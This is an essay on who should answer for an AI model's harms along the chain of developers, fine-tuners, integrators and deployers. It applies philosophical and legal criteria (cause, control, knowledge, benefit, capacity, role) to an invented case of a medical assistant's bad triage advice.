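# Who is responsible for an AI model: criteria for assigning stewardship of its development and use

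## What it means to be responsible for an AI model

Being responsible for an AI model means having a duty to look after it, to answer for what it does, or to put things right when it does harm. People dispute who has which duty because a model seldom stays with one party. The organisation that trains it may pass it to others who alter it and build products on it, and the people who rely on its output may never have heard of any of them. The disputes are harder to settle because the parties often use "responsible" in different senses.

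A model is a trained network, in practice a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A system is the product built around a model, including the screen a person types into, the instructions sent with every question, and the checks on the model's output. Often one party controls the model and another controls the system.

### From training to use

A language model's developer is the organisation that trains it. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) stress that nobody trains such a model for any particular job beyond that prediction. People can later adapt it to many jobs. The developer knows the model's data, the tests it ran and the faults it found. It does not know what the model will end up doing, and its tests are a poor guide to how well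 the model will do it. Wang and colleagues describe the link between general capabilities and performance on a real task as "often quite tenuous".

Some developers keep a model's weights and sell access. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. A downstream modifier may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text to make it better in some field. Because the model already works, the modifier can do this without knowing how it was built, and without the developer knowing what the modifier intends. The modifier sees its own text and the model's behaviour on whatever tests the modifier thought to run.

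An integrator builds the model into a system for a particular purpose. It writes the standing instructions and decides which questions the system takes and what happens in doubtful cases. It knows the product well but usually receives the model as a finished thing. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in its work, and it sees what the others do not: real people typing real questions, and the complaints afterwards. At the far end is the person whom Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the recipient, who experiences the result without having had any part in producing it. (Their other labels need translating. They use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model and "user" for the bank or hospital that the EU's AI Act calls the deployer.)

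Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture of how the whole chain works, and they give three reasons why an organisation at the end of it may not know of risks that others built in earlier. Suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks come from the way the parts interact, and show only once the system is in use. Disclosure by suppliers would address the first problem but do little about the other two. That is a reason for information to travel in both directions, as NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government agency's policy report, recommends. Developers would tell deployers what uses they had in mind, and deployers would report back what they changed and what happened. Those reports may reveal faults that no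 one could find by examining any one part.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. Lab A trains a language model and publishes the weights, with test results for general use but none for medicine. Volunteer project B fine-tunes the model on medical text and publishes the result for free. Company C builds an assistant on B's model that tells patients how urgently to seek care. Hospital D puts the assistant on its website. One night a patient describes chest pain to the assistant, reads that it can wait until morning, waits, and suffers heart damage that prompt treatment would have limited.

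The error may have come from bad advice in A's training data. Perhaps B's medical text described mostly textbook heart attacks and few atypical ones. C may have told the assistant to discourage unnecessary emergency visits, and D had no nurse reading the conversations at night. Each of these choices may also have been harmless on its own. Wang and colleagues argue that later uses of a general-purpose model change the product itself, so after fine-tuning and integration nobody can cleanly determine who is responsible for which aspect of its behaviour.

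The parties also have little reason to volunteer to take responsibility. Norhashim writes in *AI Governance Roundtable #1* that developers want to market their models without significant liability for what deployers do with them, while deployers want no liability for factors beyond their control. The document records discussions among industry, government and academics convened by AI Singapore. In the invented case, each of the four organisations could say "we are not responsible" and be right in some sense of the word.

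### Six things the word can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to distinguish these senses in a 1967 essay, included the next year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. He used the story of a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reprints and analyzes in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which is role-responsibility. He was drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he could understand and control them. The courts held him legally responsible, both criminally and civilly, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart groups legal and moral responsibility together as liability-responsibility.

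Disputes about AI need a slightly different list. This one treats capacity only as a condition of blame, and splits liability into deserving blame and owing compensation, since either can apply without the other. It also adds two senses, owing an explanation and having to put things right.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Even weather can have it, as when Hart's captain maintained that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck. "The model was responsible for the bad advice" uses the word in the same sense. The sentence may well be true, but the patient can't learn from it whom to sue. Hart noticed that tense gives a clue to which sense is meant. Saying that a living person *was* responsible for a loss refers to cause, while saying that she *is* responsible refers to liability. In the invented case, A, B, C and D were all very probably among the causes.

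Hart ties a role to fairly complex duties that call for care over a long period, but he interprets this loosely. If two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role. Hospital D clearly has a role towards its patients. By Hart's standard, so does a volunteer in project B who has agreed to deal with error reports, even without a contract or a wage, though that role concerns the reports and not the patient. It is much less clear whether lab A has any role towards a patient it could not have known about. Boxer would widen the notion to cover every normal adult, who is responsible for keeping their own actions within the limits of morality. This would include the people at lab A, but it would give them very little guidance about chest pain.

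Blame requires more than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the usual condition that a person must have been able to influence the event, and notes that computing obscures the connection between what people do and what follows. If C's engineers had seen the assistant underrate chest pain in testing and released it anyway, they could be blamed. But if every party had taken reasonable care, there might be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. C might still owe the patient money, because under strict liability a party must pay even if it was not at fault. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry says that writers often conflate responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay leaves out much of what is useful in the idea of responsibility.

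Above all, it leaves out explanation. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), Gardner objects that Hart's approach centres too much on blame. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to give an account of oneself as a rational being, by justifying or excusing what one did. Someone who is pushed into a bystander cannot do that for the collision, because they were moved much as a piece of furniture would be. When C answers "The model produced it", it similarly leaves out its own people as agents, although they chose the model and wrote the instructions, and had reasons for both. The assistant cannot give the account for them either. Reed and colleagues note that a language model can give a plausible explanation when asked for its reasons, but that the explanation has no necessary connection with the truth.

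Remedial responsibility, or having to put things right, concerns what to do next and need not wait for a verdict on fault. In the invented case, other patients may have received the same advice by the morning after the injury. D can switch the assistant off and phone them. It may be the only party with their numbers, and it should start calling regardless of who turns out to have been at fault. B is better placed to correct the medical version of the model, but that could take weeks.

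"Responsible" is also used as praise for taking one's duties seriously, as in "responsible AI" or "a responsible developer." Boxer argues that this sense is different from actually having those duties. A company may earn the praise without settling who answers to the patient.

### Stewardship and accountability

Most of the work of looking after a model comes before any injury, and "steward" is a good name for whoever has to do it. *The Virtues of Stewardship* (Welchman, 1999), an essay in environmental ethics, describes a social role in which a person devotes substantial thought and effort over time to maintaining or improving the condition of something, and not primarily for their own sake. Museum curators, regents and parents are all stewards, and none of them need to own what they care for. Stewardship consists mainly of duties, whereas ownership consists mainly of rights, often including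 the right to neglect a thing or get rid of it. In the invented case, A may hold whatever rights exist in the original weights but be unable to recall any copies, while B's volunteers may be the only people maintaining the medical version even though they own almost nothing.

Welchman accepts that stewards may draw a salary, so long as it is not their main or only incentive. Company C, which sells its assistant for profit, would probably fail that test. But Welchman is asking what moves people to take up stewardship willingly. Anyone who assigns stewardship to a firm can demand conduct but not a motive, so something else must replace the benevolence and loyalty in Welchman's account. Answerability could replace them, since the definition by Worrell and Appleby (2000), in *Stewardship of Natural Resources*, requires the steward to accept significant answerability to society. Under a definition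 that combines the two accounts, a steward is someone to whom others entrust the continuing care of a thing for others' sake, and who must account to them for it, whether or not the steward owns it.

Management researchers have a different stewardship theory, which they developed as an alternative to agency theory. Agency theory assumes that managers pursue their own interests, so shareholders must control them. Stewardship theory describes managers whose motives already match the objectives of those they serve. It has a serious weakness as a basis for looking after a medical model, even if it may describe some managers fairly, because managers serve the owners or the organisation, not the patient. C's managers could be good stewards in this sense and still cut corners on chest pain.

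So the steward needs someone to answer to. The standard account of accountability comes from the public administration scholar Bovens (2007), whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Every part is necessary. Without possible consequences, the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone is not enough, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. In the invented case, Project B could publish its training text and test results in full and still be accountable to nobody.

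Hospital D has the opposite problem of answering to several forums. A court may hear the patient's claim, an inspector may examine the hospital's procedures, a professional body may call the doctors to account, and journalists will ask questions. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The forums want different information and apply different standards, so D can satisfy one while failing another.

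### The problem of many hands

The opposite and better-known difficulty is the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to government decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s and identified other obstacles to assigning responsibility: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and owners claim software as property while disclaiming liability for it.

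The phrase covers two situations that call for different treatment. In the first, several people are each responsible for a different feature of the outcome, and the task is to work out who is responsible for which feature. In the second, no individual is responsible for the outcome, so investigation cannot identify one.

Bovens lists four ways a forum can respond to a large public organisation. First, it can hold the organisation itself to account. In the invented case, this works for A, C and D, but B may be a loose set of contributors with no legal existence, and open-source projects diffuse responsibility among many independent people, according to Norhashim's report. Second, the forum can start at the top and let blame pass down the chain of command. The invented case has no top, because D cannot give orders to C's engineers and C has no authority over B. Third, the forum can pick any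 member and hold that one to account for everything. Bovens thinks this is hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions because it ignores how much each person did, though joint and several liability similarly lets an injured person claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Fourth, the forum can judge each person on their own contribution.

Bovens finds this last approach morally far more adequate. Thompson also defends personal responsibility, which he bases on what a person caused and willed, and he rejects the hierarchical and collective answers as distortions. But this approach is also the hardest to apply to a chain of AI suppliers. If Wang and colleagues are right that nobody can cleanly separate a modified model into its original parts, a court has to establish how each party changed the model, what the change did and how that bears on the harm, and every step takes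 time and money. They don't conclude from this that developers should escape responsibility, since developers keep access to the core components and can control what they release. After A has published its weights, though, it has lost most of that control.

### What an assignment has to settle

Much of the responsibility for looking after an AI model can be assigned in advance, which is better than waiting for an injury to work out who was responsible. Bovens's questions about accountability are a starting point: who must give an account, to whom, about what, and why they are obliged to.

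An assignment of stewardship has to specify what it covers. In the invented case there are at least four things to look after: A's original weights, B's medical version, C's assistant and D's night-time service. A party can be steward of one without having any say over another. The assignment also has to state which kind of responsibility it confers, because a volunteer might reasonably accept a duty to repair the medical version but refuse to promise the patient compensation. It has to give the steward the means to do the job, such as access to complaints and the authority to withdraw a version. It also needs a start date and a rule for how the duty ends, or B's volunteers will drift away and leave a model that hospitals still use.

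The remaining question is why the duty should fall on this party rather than another. C chose the purpose, D had the patients, A had the money and the expertise, and B made the last change to the weights. Each of these facts is a reason to assign the duty to the party it describes.

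## Choosing the criteria: cause, control, knowledge, benefit, capacity and role

Arguments about who should answer for an AI model usually rest on one of six facts about a party: that it helped cause the harm, had control, knew or should have known of the danger, profited, can put things right, or took on the job. Each fact can serve as a general criterion for choosing the responsible party. The six criteria lead to different answers in the invented case of the patient with chest pain.

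People disagree about the criteria partly because they have different purposes. Cause and knowledge concern what people have already done, while capacity concerns what they can do next. Someone who wants justice for the injured patient will therefore care more about cause and knowledge than someone who wants to protect the next patient. Both aims are reasonable, and one criterion is unlikely to serve both equally well.

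### Cause

One criterion is cause, the idea that whoever creates a problem should fix it. Its best-known version is the polluter-pays principle in climate ethics, under which countries that have emitted more greenhouse gas should pay more to deal with the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* describes this principle alongside its rivals.

In the invented case, the criterion of cause makes everybody responsible, because a different choice by any of the four organisations might have sent the patient to hospital that night. The strangers whose web pages A trained on also contributed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that causal responsibility is hard to trace when many people are involved, but cause would still make everybody responsible even if each contribution were clear. A formal measure of causal share is useful only after somebody has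 decided which contributors count.

A stronger objection is that the criterion of cause can hold people responsible for harm they didn't know they were causing. Critics of the polluter-pays principle point out that few people knew before 1990 that greenhouse gases could change the climate, so it seems unfair to charge countries for their earlier emissions. The philosopher Henry Shue replies that a country can be liable for harm it caused without being morally to blame for it.

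*Reparative Justice* (2018) takes a position between these two. A person can owe repair without deserving full moral blame, but their conduct must be faulty enough that it is better for them to bear the cost than for the victim to bear it or for people who did nothing wrong to share it. This comparison is useful in the invented case because someone would still have to bear the cost if C did not. If C told the assistant to discourage emergency visits and never tested it on chest pain, C's conduct is probably faulty enough, even if nobody there meant any harm. B's volunteers are a harder case because they may have overlooked a gap in their medical text, but they were giving the model away.

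### Control

There is little point in giving a duty to someone who can't carry it out. Razis, in *Deployers and developers*, makes this argument about the AI law that Colorado enacted in 2024. Deployers decide how to configure a tool and how to use it in decisions about people, but they typically do not design it. Developers design and train it, but cannot control what their customers do with it. Razis concludes that each should have duties matching what it controls and can see. (Razis is a policy manager at Workday, which sells software for managing staff, so the company has an interest in its customers carrying a share.)

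C had most of the control that mattered to the patient. It wrote the assistant's instructions and could have stopped the assistant from telling someone with chest pain to wait. D could switch the assistant off. B could publish a better version but could not change the copy C was running, and A had given up nearly all control when it published the weights.

The main problem with the control criterion is that a party can give control away. A could have kept its model on its own servers and watched for medical use. If only control at the moment of injury counts, A could escape responsibility by publishing the weights, and D could do so by signing a contract that forbids it to change the assistant's settings.

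Defenders of the control criterion can answer that A had control before release, when it decided which tests to run, what warnings to attach and whether to publish at all. This answer seems right, but it makes control a much less selective criterion, because every developer controlled something at some time. Whether A used its control badly depends on what it could have known when it decided to publish.

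### Knowledge

Knowledge distinguishes a choice from an accident. Engineers who release a product they have watched fail clearly know the risk, but few cases are that clear, so the usual test is foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable party in the same position would have realised.

By that test, C is still the most exposed. It was building a product to tell patients how urgently they needed care, and some of those patients were bound to have chest pain. B could foresee medical use, since its version was meant for that, but it may not have expected a hospital to rely on that version with no clinician present. D knew that nobody read the conversations at night. A could foresee that people would ask a general-purpose model medical questions, but it could not have predicted this product.

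Applied carelessly, the knowledge criterion would reward a party for knowing little about its product's faults because it never tested the product. Buddeberg (2026) reports in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the philosopher Iris Marion Young had a related complaint about ordinary ideas of liability, which she thought let people excuse themselves by pleading that they did not know enough. Foreseeability partly addresses this complaint because it covers what a party would have found if it had looked, which in effect creates a duty to test.

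The duty to test falls on several parties, because they can learn different things. Razis points out that a developer with hundreds or thousands of customers can't reproduce the conditions at each of them, so the developer's tests and a deployer's can't replace each other. A could have published a basic medical test. C could have run a few hundred descriptions of chest pain through the finished assistant, and D could have checked how its own patients used it. The criterion can't be used to assign responsibility for faults that no reasonable test would reveal.

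### Benefit

In climate ethics, the beneficiary-pays principle holds that those who have gained from emissions should bear more of the cost. The principle is appealing in a commercial setting because C sold the assistant, D presumably saved on staff, and it seems unfair for them to keep the gains and leave the patient with the losses. A may have gained reputation or customers for its other products, though that would be hard to quantify. B's volunteers gained almost nothing.

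The encyclopedia reports the objection that benefit is a weak reason for holding people responsible, because they often can't control whether they benefit. Someone born in a rich country, for example, did not choose to benefit from a century of cheap coal. The objection is much weaker against C and D, who signed a contract to get their benefits.

There is a stronger case against treating every beneficiary alike. Thousands of patients may have had quick and correct answers from an assistant that gave one patient a harmful answer, and hardly anyone would ask them to compensate that patient. An insurance fund that added a few cents to the price of each conversation would do roughly that, and it might be a reasonable idea. People who cause harm without benefiting are a harder problem for this criterion. A volunteer who publishes a dangerous model for free has gained nothing and might still have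 a great deal to answer for. Benefit is therefore a better guide to who should help cover the costs of harm than to who should do the work of stewardship.

### Capacity

Philosophers often illustrate capacity with a drowning child. The best swimmer on the beach should go in, even if they had nothing to do with how the child got into the water, because the priority is to get the child out.

After the injury, who is best able to act depends on the task. D is best placed to warn other patients and B to correct the medical version, while C can change the instructions within hours and A may have the most money. Judging by capacity therefore makes different people responsible for different tasks, which is fairly realistic but doesn't give a single answer.

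Miller (2001), in the political philosophy paper *Distributing responsibilities*, argues that capacity combines how effective a rescuer would be with how much the rescue would burden them. The two can conflict, since the strongest swimmer may also be the most frightened. Miller thinks we have to weigh effectiveness against burden before we can say whose capacity is greatest.

Ballivian (2019) disagrees in a personal blog post, *The Capacity to Aid*. Suppose two equally good swimmers are on the beach, one in a swimsuit and the other in work clothes that the sea will ruin. Ballivian thinks they have the same capacity and equally strong obligations. Fear would reduce a swimmer's capacity only if it made the rescue less likely to succeed. That seems right for a drowning child, since almost no one would weigh a life against a set of clothes. But looking after a medical assistant, unlike a single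 rescue, involves dividing a limited budget among precautions. Cost therefore has to be considered, whether or not it is part of the meaning of "capacity".

Relying on capacity can also burden capable parties while those at fault escape responsibility. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, makes this objection to Miller's theory, under which a state could be to blame for causing suffering in another state and still have no duty to relieve it. The usual reply is that the party who acts need not be the one who finally pays. D phones the patients tonight and recovers the cost from C later. But this works only if someone later makes C pay, and the record on AI is not encouraging. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 AI-related incidents and sorted the responses by four goals: acknowledging the harm, attributing responsibility,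 providing remedies and changing the system. Most of the effort went into early, symbolic steps, with little action towards accountability or structural reform.

### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

Capacity also matters before an accident. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the sum of the harm accidents do and the money people spend avoiding them. One way to do this is to hold liable the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. A party that expects to pay for the harm has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

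As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each deployment of an assistant like C's carries a 5% chance of a €1 million harm, so the expected harm is €50,000. For €20,000, C could add a filter that sends anyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency number. D could pay staff €60,000 to review conversations, or A could retrain its model for €400,000. Assume, generously, that any one of these measures would remove the risk completely.

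| | One deployment | Forty deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if nobody acts | €50,000 | €2,000,000 |
| A filter by each integrator | €20,000 | €800,000 |
| Staff review by each hospital | €60,000 | €2,400,000 |
| One retraining by A | €400,000 | €400,000 |

With one deployment, C should act. D's review would cost more than the harm it prevents, so on these figures it would not be worth doing even if C refused to add the filter. Now suppose that forty integrators have built assistants on A's model, each with the same risk. Their filters would cost €800,000 in all, while one retraining would still cost €400,000. A is now the cheapest avoider, although neither its model nor its costs have changed. The two approaches cost the same at twenty deployments, and retraining is cheaper above that number.

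This assumes that the retrained model reaches people. A can't recall the weights it has already published. If only half of the forty integrators move to the new version, the other twenty still need filters, which cost another €400,000, and A's advantage disappears. B would also have to repeat its fine-tuning. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, so the case for making that developer act is stronger.

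Taken literally, the test absurdly makes the patient the least-cost avoider, since they could have ignored the assistant and taken a taxi to the hospital. But the patient was asking because they did not know whether to go. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi asked instead which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. The patient clearly was not in that position, and A may not be either, even with forty deployments, because it may not know that the forty integrators exist. The least-cost avoider needs information as well as low costs, so someone downstream has to tell A who is using its model.

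A more basic objection is that cheapness has nothing to do with fairness. D escapes responsibility because its nurses are expensive, but many people will feel that it owes the patient something whatever they cost. Calabresi's defenders can reply that the test is for choosing precautions, and that other grounds can settle what D owes.

### Accepted role

That feeling comes from D's role. D runs a hospital and put the assistant on its website for patients to use. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* draws on the philosophers Gary Watson and T. M. Scanlon for the view that responsibility depends on relationships. People in a relationship demand certain conduct from one another and hold each other responsible for breaking its norms. The relationship between patients and hospitals has old and demanding norms, whereas the patient has almost no relationship with lab A.

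By this criterion, D is responsible for the patient's care, and C is responsible to D for supplying a product fit for the purpose it advertised. The volunteers in project B who agreed to deal with error reports are responsible for doing so. Accepted roles also have a practical advantage. The people who hold them usually know that they do, so they are more likely to be watching when the first complaint arrives.

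But people can define their own roles to suit themselves. A may exclude medical use in its licence, B may label its version "for research only", and C may describe the assistant in its terms as a source of information rather than advice. D can add a line telling worried patients to see a doctor. Each has then declined the role, and none has accepted responsibility for what happens to a patient who follows the advice.

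Adams (2014) offers a partial reply in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*. Social arrangements commonly establish responsibilities, but we can always ask how ethically compelling those responsibilities are. We can ask the same about an arrangement that omits a responsibility. Razis gives the example of American employers, who can't transfer their duty not to discriminate to their software vendor. A hospital's duty to its patients seems like a good candidate for the same rule. The reply is much weaker for A, which never dealt with the patient.

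### Why Miller combines the criteria

Miller describes remedial responsibility as a special obligation that the responsible party does not share equally with everyone else. Any of several connections can create it, and Miller's list had six by the time of *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). A party may be morally responsible for someone's condition, have caused it, or be "outcome responsible" for it, which roughly means that it is fair for the party to bear the result even if it deserves no blame. The party may also have benefited, be able to help, or belong to the same community as the person in need. According to Dzah, who wrote a thesis on the book, Miller gives these connections equal weight and considers them together.

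Miller's list omits control and knowledge, though both matter in deciding whether a party is morally or outcome responsible. It also omits accepted role, to which community is only loosely related. The theory is still easy to apply to the invented case. C helped cause the injury, profited from the assistant, can change the assistant and may be to blame. D also contributed and benefited, is best able to reach the other patients, and probably serves the community they live in. B has a causal connection and some capacity, while A has a weak causal connection and a good deal of capacity. On Miller's approach, C and D are the most strongly connected, but A and B remain candidates for responsibility.

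Ranking the connections, so that fault always came before benefit, say, and benefit before capacity, would be tidier but unattractive. *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (Brooks, 2011) quotes Miller's starting point, which is that it is "morally intolerable" for people to go on suffering when someone could relieve it, and that we are bound to hold somebody responsible for doing so. Yet if fault always came first, D could wait for a finding about C before phoning anyone. Putting capacity first could leave a rich lab with almost no connection to the injury paying for C's carelessness. Connections also vary in strength, and a ranking would let a weak connection of one kind outweigh a strong one of another.

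Weighting the criteria equally leaves it unclear how to compare C's profits with D's closeness to the patients, and a party that dislikes the answer can always dispute the weighing. Brooks also finds a flaw in Miller's procedure and proposes a two-tier replacement. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) also reworks Miller, using three criteria: an urgent need, the capacity to meet it and a special relationship to the situation.

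Two steps of this kind could work for an AI chain. The first would be to identify who can do a particular job, and the second to choose among those parties by cause, fault, benefit or role. Phoning the patients would go to D at the first step because nobody else can do it. Compensation would need the second step because more than one party can pay. This probably gives up some of the flexibility Miller wanted, but a hospital manager could follow it even in the middle of the night.

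### Young and the wider pattern

Young was interested in problems for which nobody in particular is to blame. For example, shoppers, retailers, factory owners and governments all take part in the arrangements that produce the conditions in which people sew cheap clothes. Young called this structural injustice and argued that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change it. The responsibility concerns the future and implies no guilt. Young meant this "social connection model" to supplement ordinary liability.

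Parties that share a responsibility must still decide what each should do, and Young suggested four things to consider. Power is the ability to change the process. A has a lot of it, and so would a large group of hospitals that refused to buy untested assistants. Privilege is the ability to absorb costs, and C has more of it than B. Those who would gain from change have an interest in it, including the people who suffer most. Groups that are already organised have collective ability, such as a doctors' association or a foundation that supports open-source projects.

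The responsibilities Young gives victims are things like speaking out, because reformers who never hear from the people affected may fix the wrong problem or decide that nothing needs fixing. These duties may lapse when resistance would be too great a burden. The injured patient owes nobody anything, but a patients' association might reasonably collect complaints about medical assistants and might notice a pattern that no single hospital could see.

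Several writers have applied Young to AI. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, argue that biased AI systems reflect an unjust society, so responsibility for fairness extends well beyond software engineers. Buddeberg combines Young with the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, for whom members of a community share responsibility for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure someone has the task of solving them. On this plausible account, when nobody has appointed a steward, everyone in a position to notice shares a duty to see that someone appoints one.

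*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies the philosopher Maeve McKeown's refinement of Young's theory to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. McKeown separates injustices that nobody could change from avoidable ones, where powerful agents could change the structure but don't. Those agents are morally responsible for acting. *The Benchmark Trap* classes the injustices of AI benchmarking as avoidable. In the invented case, A ran general tests but none for medicine. If the whole field rewards general scores, A was following common practice, but a large lab has more power than most to change that practice.

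A long-standing worry about Young's approach is that if everybody shares a responsibility, nobody has to answer for it. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, calls this the punishment dilemma. Blame suits structural harm badly because there is no identifiable perpetrator, but impunity is intolerable. Guljar still defends Young's model. The dilemma is less serious for a single injury, because the patient was using one assistant with four known organisations behind it, and ordinary questions about fault and role apply. Young's model is more useful for asking why hospitals were buying untested assistants.

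### What experts think and what the software industry wants

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries how they weigh these criteria. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

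The experts rated how responsible seven types of actor are for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by capability, obligation and causal influence. Capability meant having the specialised skills and resources needed to address a risk. Obligation was the extent to which an actor should take the lead, and causal influence was the extent to which it causes or contributes to the harm. Capability and causal influence overlap with the criteria of capacity and cause, while obligation comes close to restating the question of who is responsible.

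Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study groups together as governance actors, received 4 or 5 for most. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it received 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts judged them and AI users the most vulnerable. Users' ratings are moderate at most in the study's results, but its discussion describes them as moderate to high for many risks, along with those of deployers and the companies that supply computing power and data.

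Many of the experts' reasons resemble the least-cost argument about forty deployments. One expert compared AI developers to social media platforms and called the platforms "the best point of intervention". Saeri and colleagues add that a measure built into one model can reduce many risks at once. Another expert argued that affected people lack the power to reduce risk and that giving them responsibility could reinforce the harm. This is nearly the opposite of Young's view about victims.

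These are strong results for developers and governments, and a legislator could reasonably cite them as evidence of what specialists expect, but they don't prove that the specialists are right. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely normative, so more data would not settle it. They asked for a single rating and did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive, so we can't tell which consideration influenced the panel. Some of the agreement may also come from the method, since the experts could see one another's answers before revising their own.

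The panel was also skewed, because some members nominated themselves and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the data or the analysis. A bank that deploys AI might prefer developers to carry the responsibility, though nothing in the study suggests that this affected the results. A bigger problem in applying the study to the invented case is that the experts rated broad categories of risk. An expert could think large labs should lead on cyberattacks without thinking that A must answer for one hospital's chest-pain advice. The study's seven types of actor also have no separate category for integrators or volunteers, so C and B would probably both have to count as specialised developers.

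BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* argues that each company's responsibilities should fit its role. BSA is a trade association for business software companies, many of which develop AI or build it into their products. Those companies have an obvious interest in limiting their duties to their own role.

BSA argues that a company should have duties it can carry out with the information it has, and that consumers are safer when the company best positioned to address a risk is required to do so. Developers, integrators and deployers each know a different part of the chain. BSA compares this to privacy law, which separates the controllers who decide why and how to process personal data from the processors who handle it on their instructions. BSA's "best positioned" standard is close to Calabresi's test, but it doesn't compare what each company would spend to avoid the harm.

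BSA considers deployers generally best positioned to arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. On that view, D in the invented example would pay €60,000 for a staff review that prevents €50,000 of harm, although C could prevent the same harm for €20,000. Real figures might favour D, but we cannot tell from a party's role whose precaution is cheaper.

BSA also treats what each company knows as largely fixed. It says developers "generally lack information about how other companies deploy their AI tools." That is often true, but a developer can ask those companies, and a law or contract can require them to answer. If ignorance limits a company's duties, the company has less reason to find out. And if each party looks after only its own part, nobody is responsible for faults that appear when the parts work together, unless someone is also assigned those faults.

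The panel and the trade association may disagree less than they seem to. Saeri and colleagues asked who should lead on whole classes of risk, and they welcome further safeguards from deployers and others as long as these don't replace the developers' own. BSA asks which legal duties each company should have, and accepts that developers should have some. The two conflict mainly when a developer could prevent a harm in hundreds of products but says that the use of those products is not its responsibility. In that case the panel has the better argument, at least if the developer knows about the fault and can still get a correction to the people using the model.

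### The criteria side by side

The least-cost avoider has its own row in this table because the test combines capacity with price.

| Criterion | Who is responsible in the invented case | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | All four organisations | No line between major and remote contributors, or between careless and innocent ones |
| Control | C, and D for switching the assistant off | Parties that gave their control away |
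| Knowledge | C first, with B and D behind it | Faults that no reasonable test would reveal |
| Benefit | C and D | Volunteers and others who do harm without gaining |
| Capacity | D for urgent calls, C for the assistant, B or A for the model | Guilty parties that can do little to help |
| Accepted role | D to the patient, and C to D | Duties that everyone has disclaimed |
| Least-cost avoider | C with one deployment, A with forty | Fairness, and costs that nobody knows |

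## Harm that nobody intended, foresaw or controlled

Suppose all four organisations in the invented case took reasonable care. Organisation A published honest test results, B had a doctor check its medical text, C tested the assistant with hundreds of descriptions of chest pain, and D read every conversation for the first month. The assistant still tells one patient to wait, because the patient used a phrase no tester had thought of. The injury is the same as before, but nobody has obviously done anything wrong.

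*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) opens with IBM's warning, on a slide from a 1979 presentation, that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Organisations now let computers make many high-stakes decisions, and philosophers have argued for two decades about who is responsible for the bad ones.

### Matthias's argument

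The usual name for the problem comes from Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap*, which begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks we treat even a candle this way. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

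Learning machines upset this arrangement, according to Matthias, whose argument has four steps:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict its particular actions, because nobody can read what it has learned and it may go on learning in use.
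3. The operator often cannot supervise it either. It may work too fast or have better information than the operator, or there may be no expert to spare.
4. Some of the machine's harmful actions are therefore outside everyone's control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

Society could avoid the problem by giving up such machines. Matthias considers that unrealistic, since simpler programs cannot do jobs like automated medical diagnosis.

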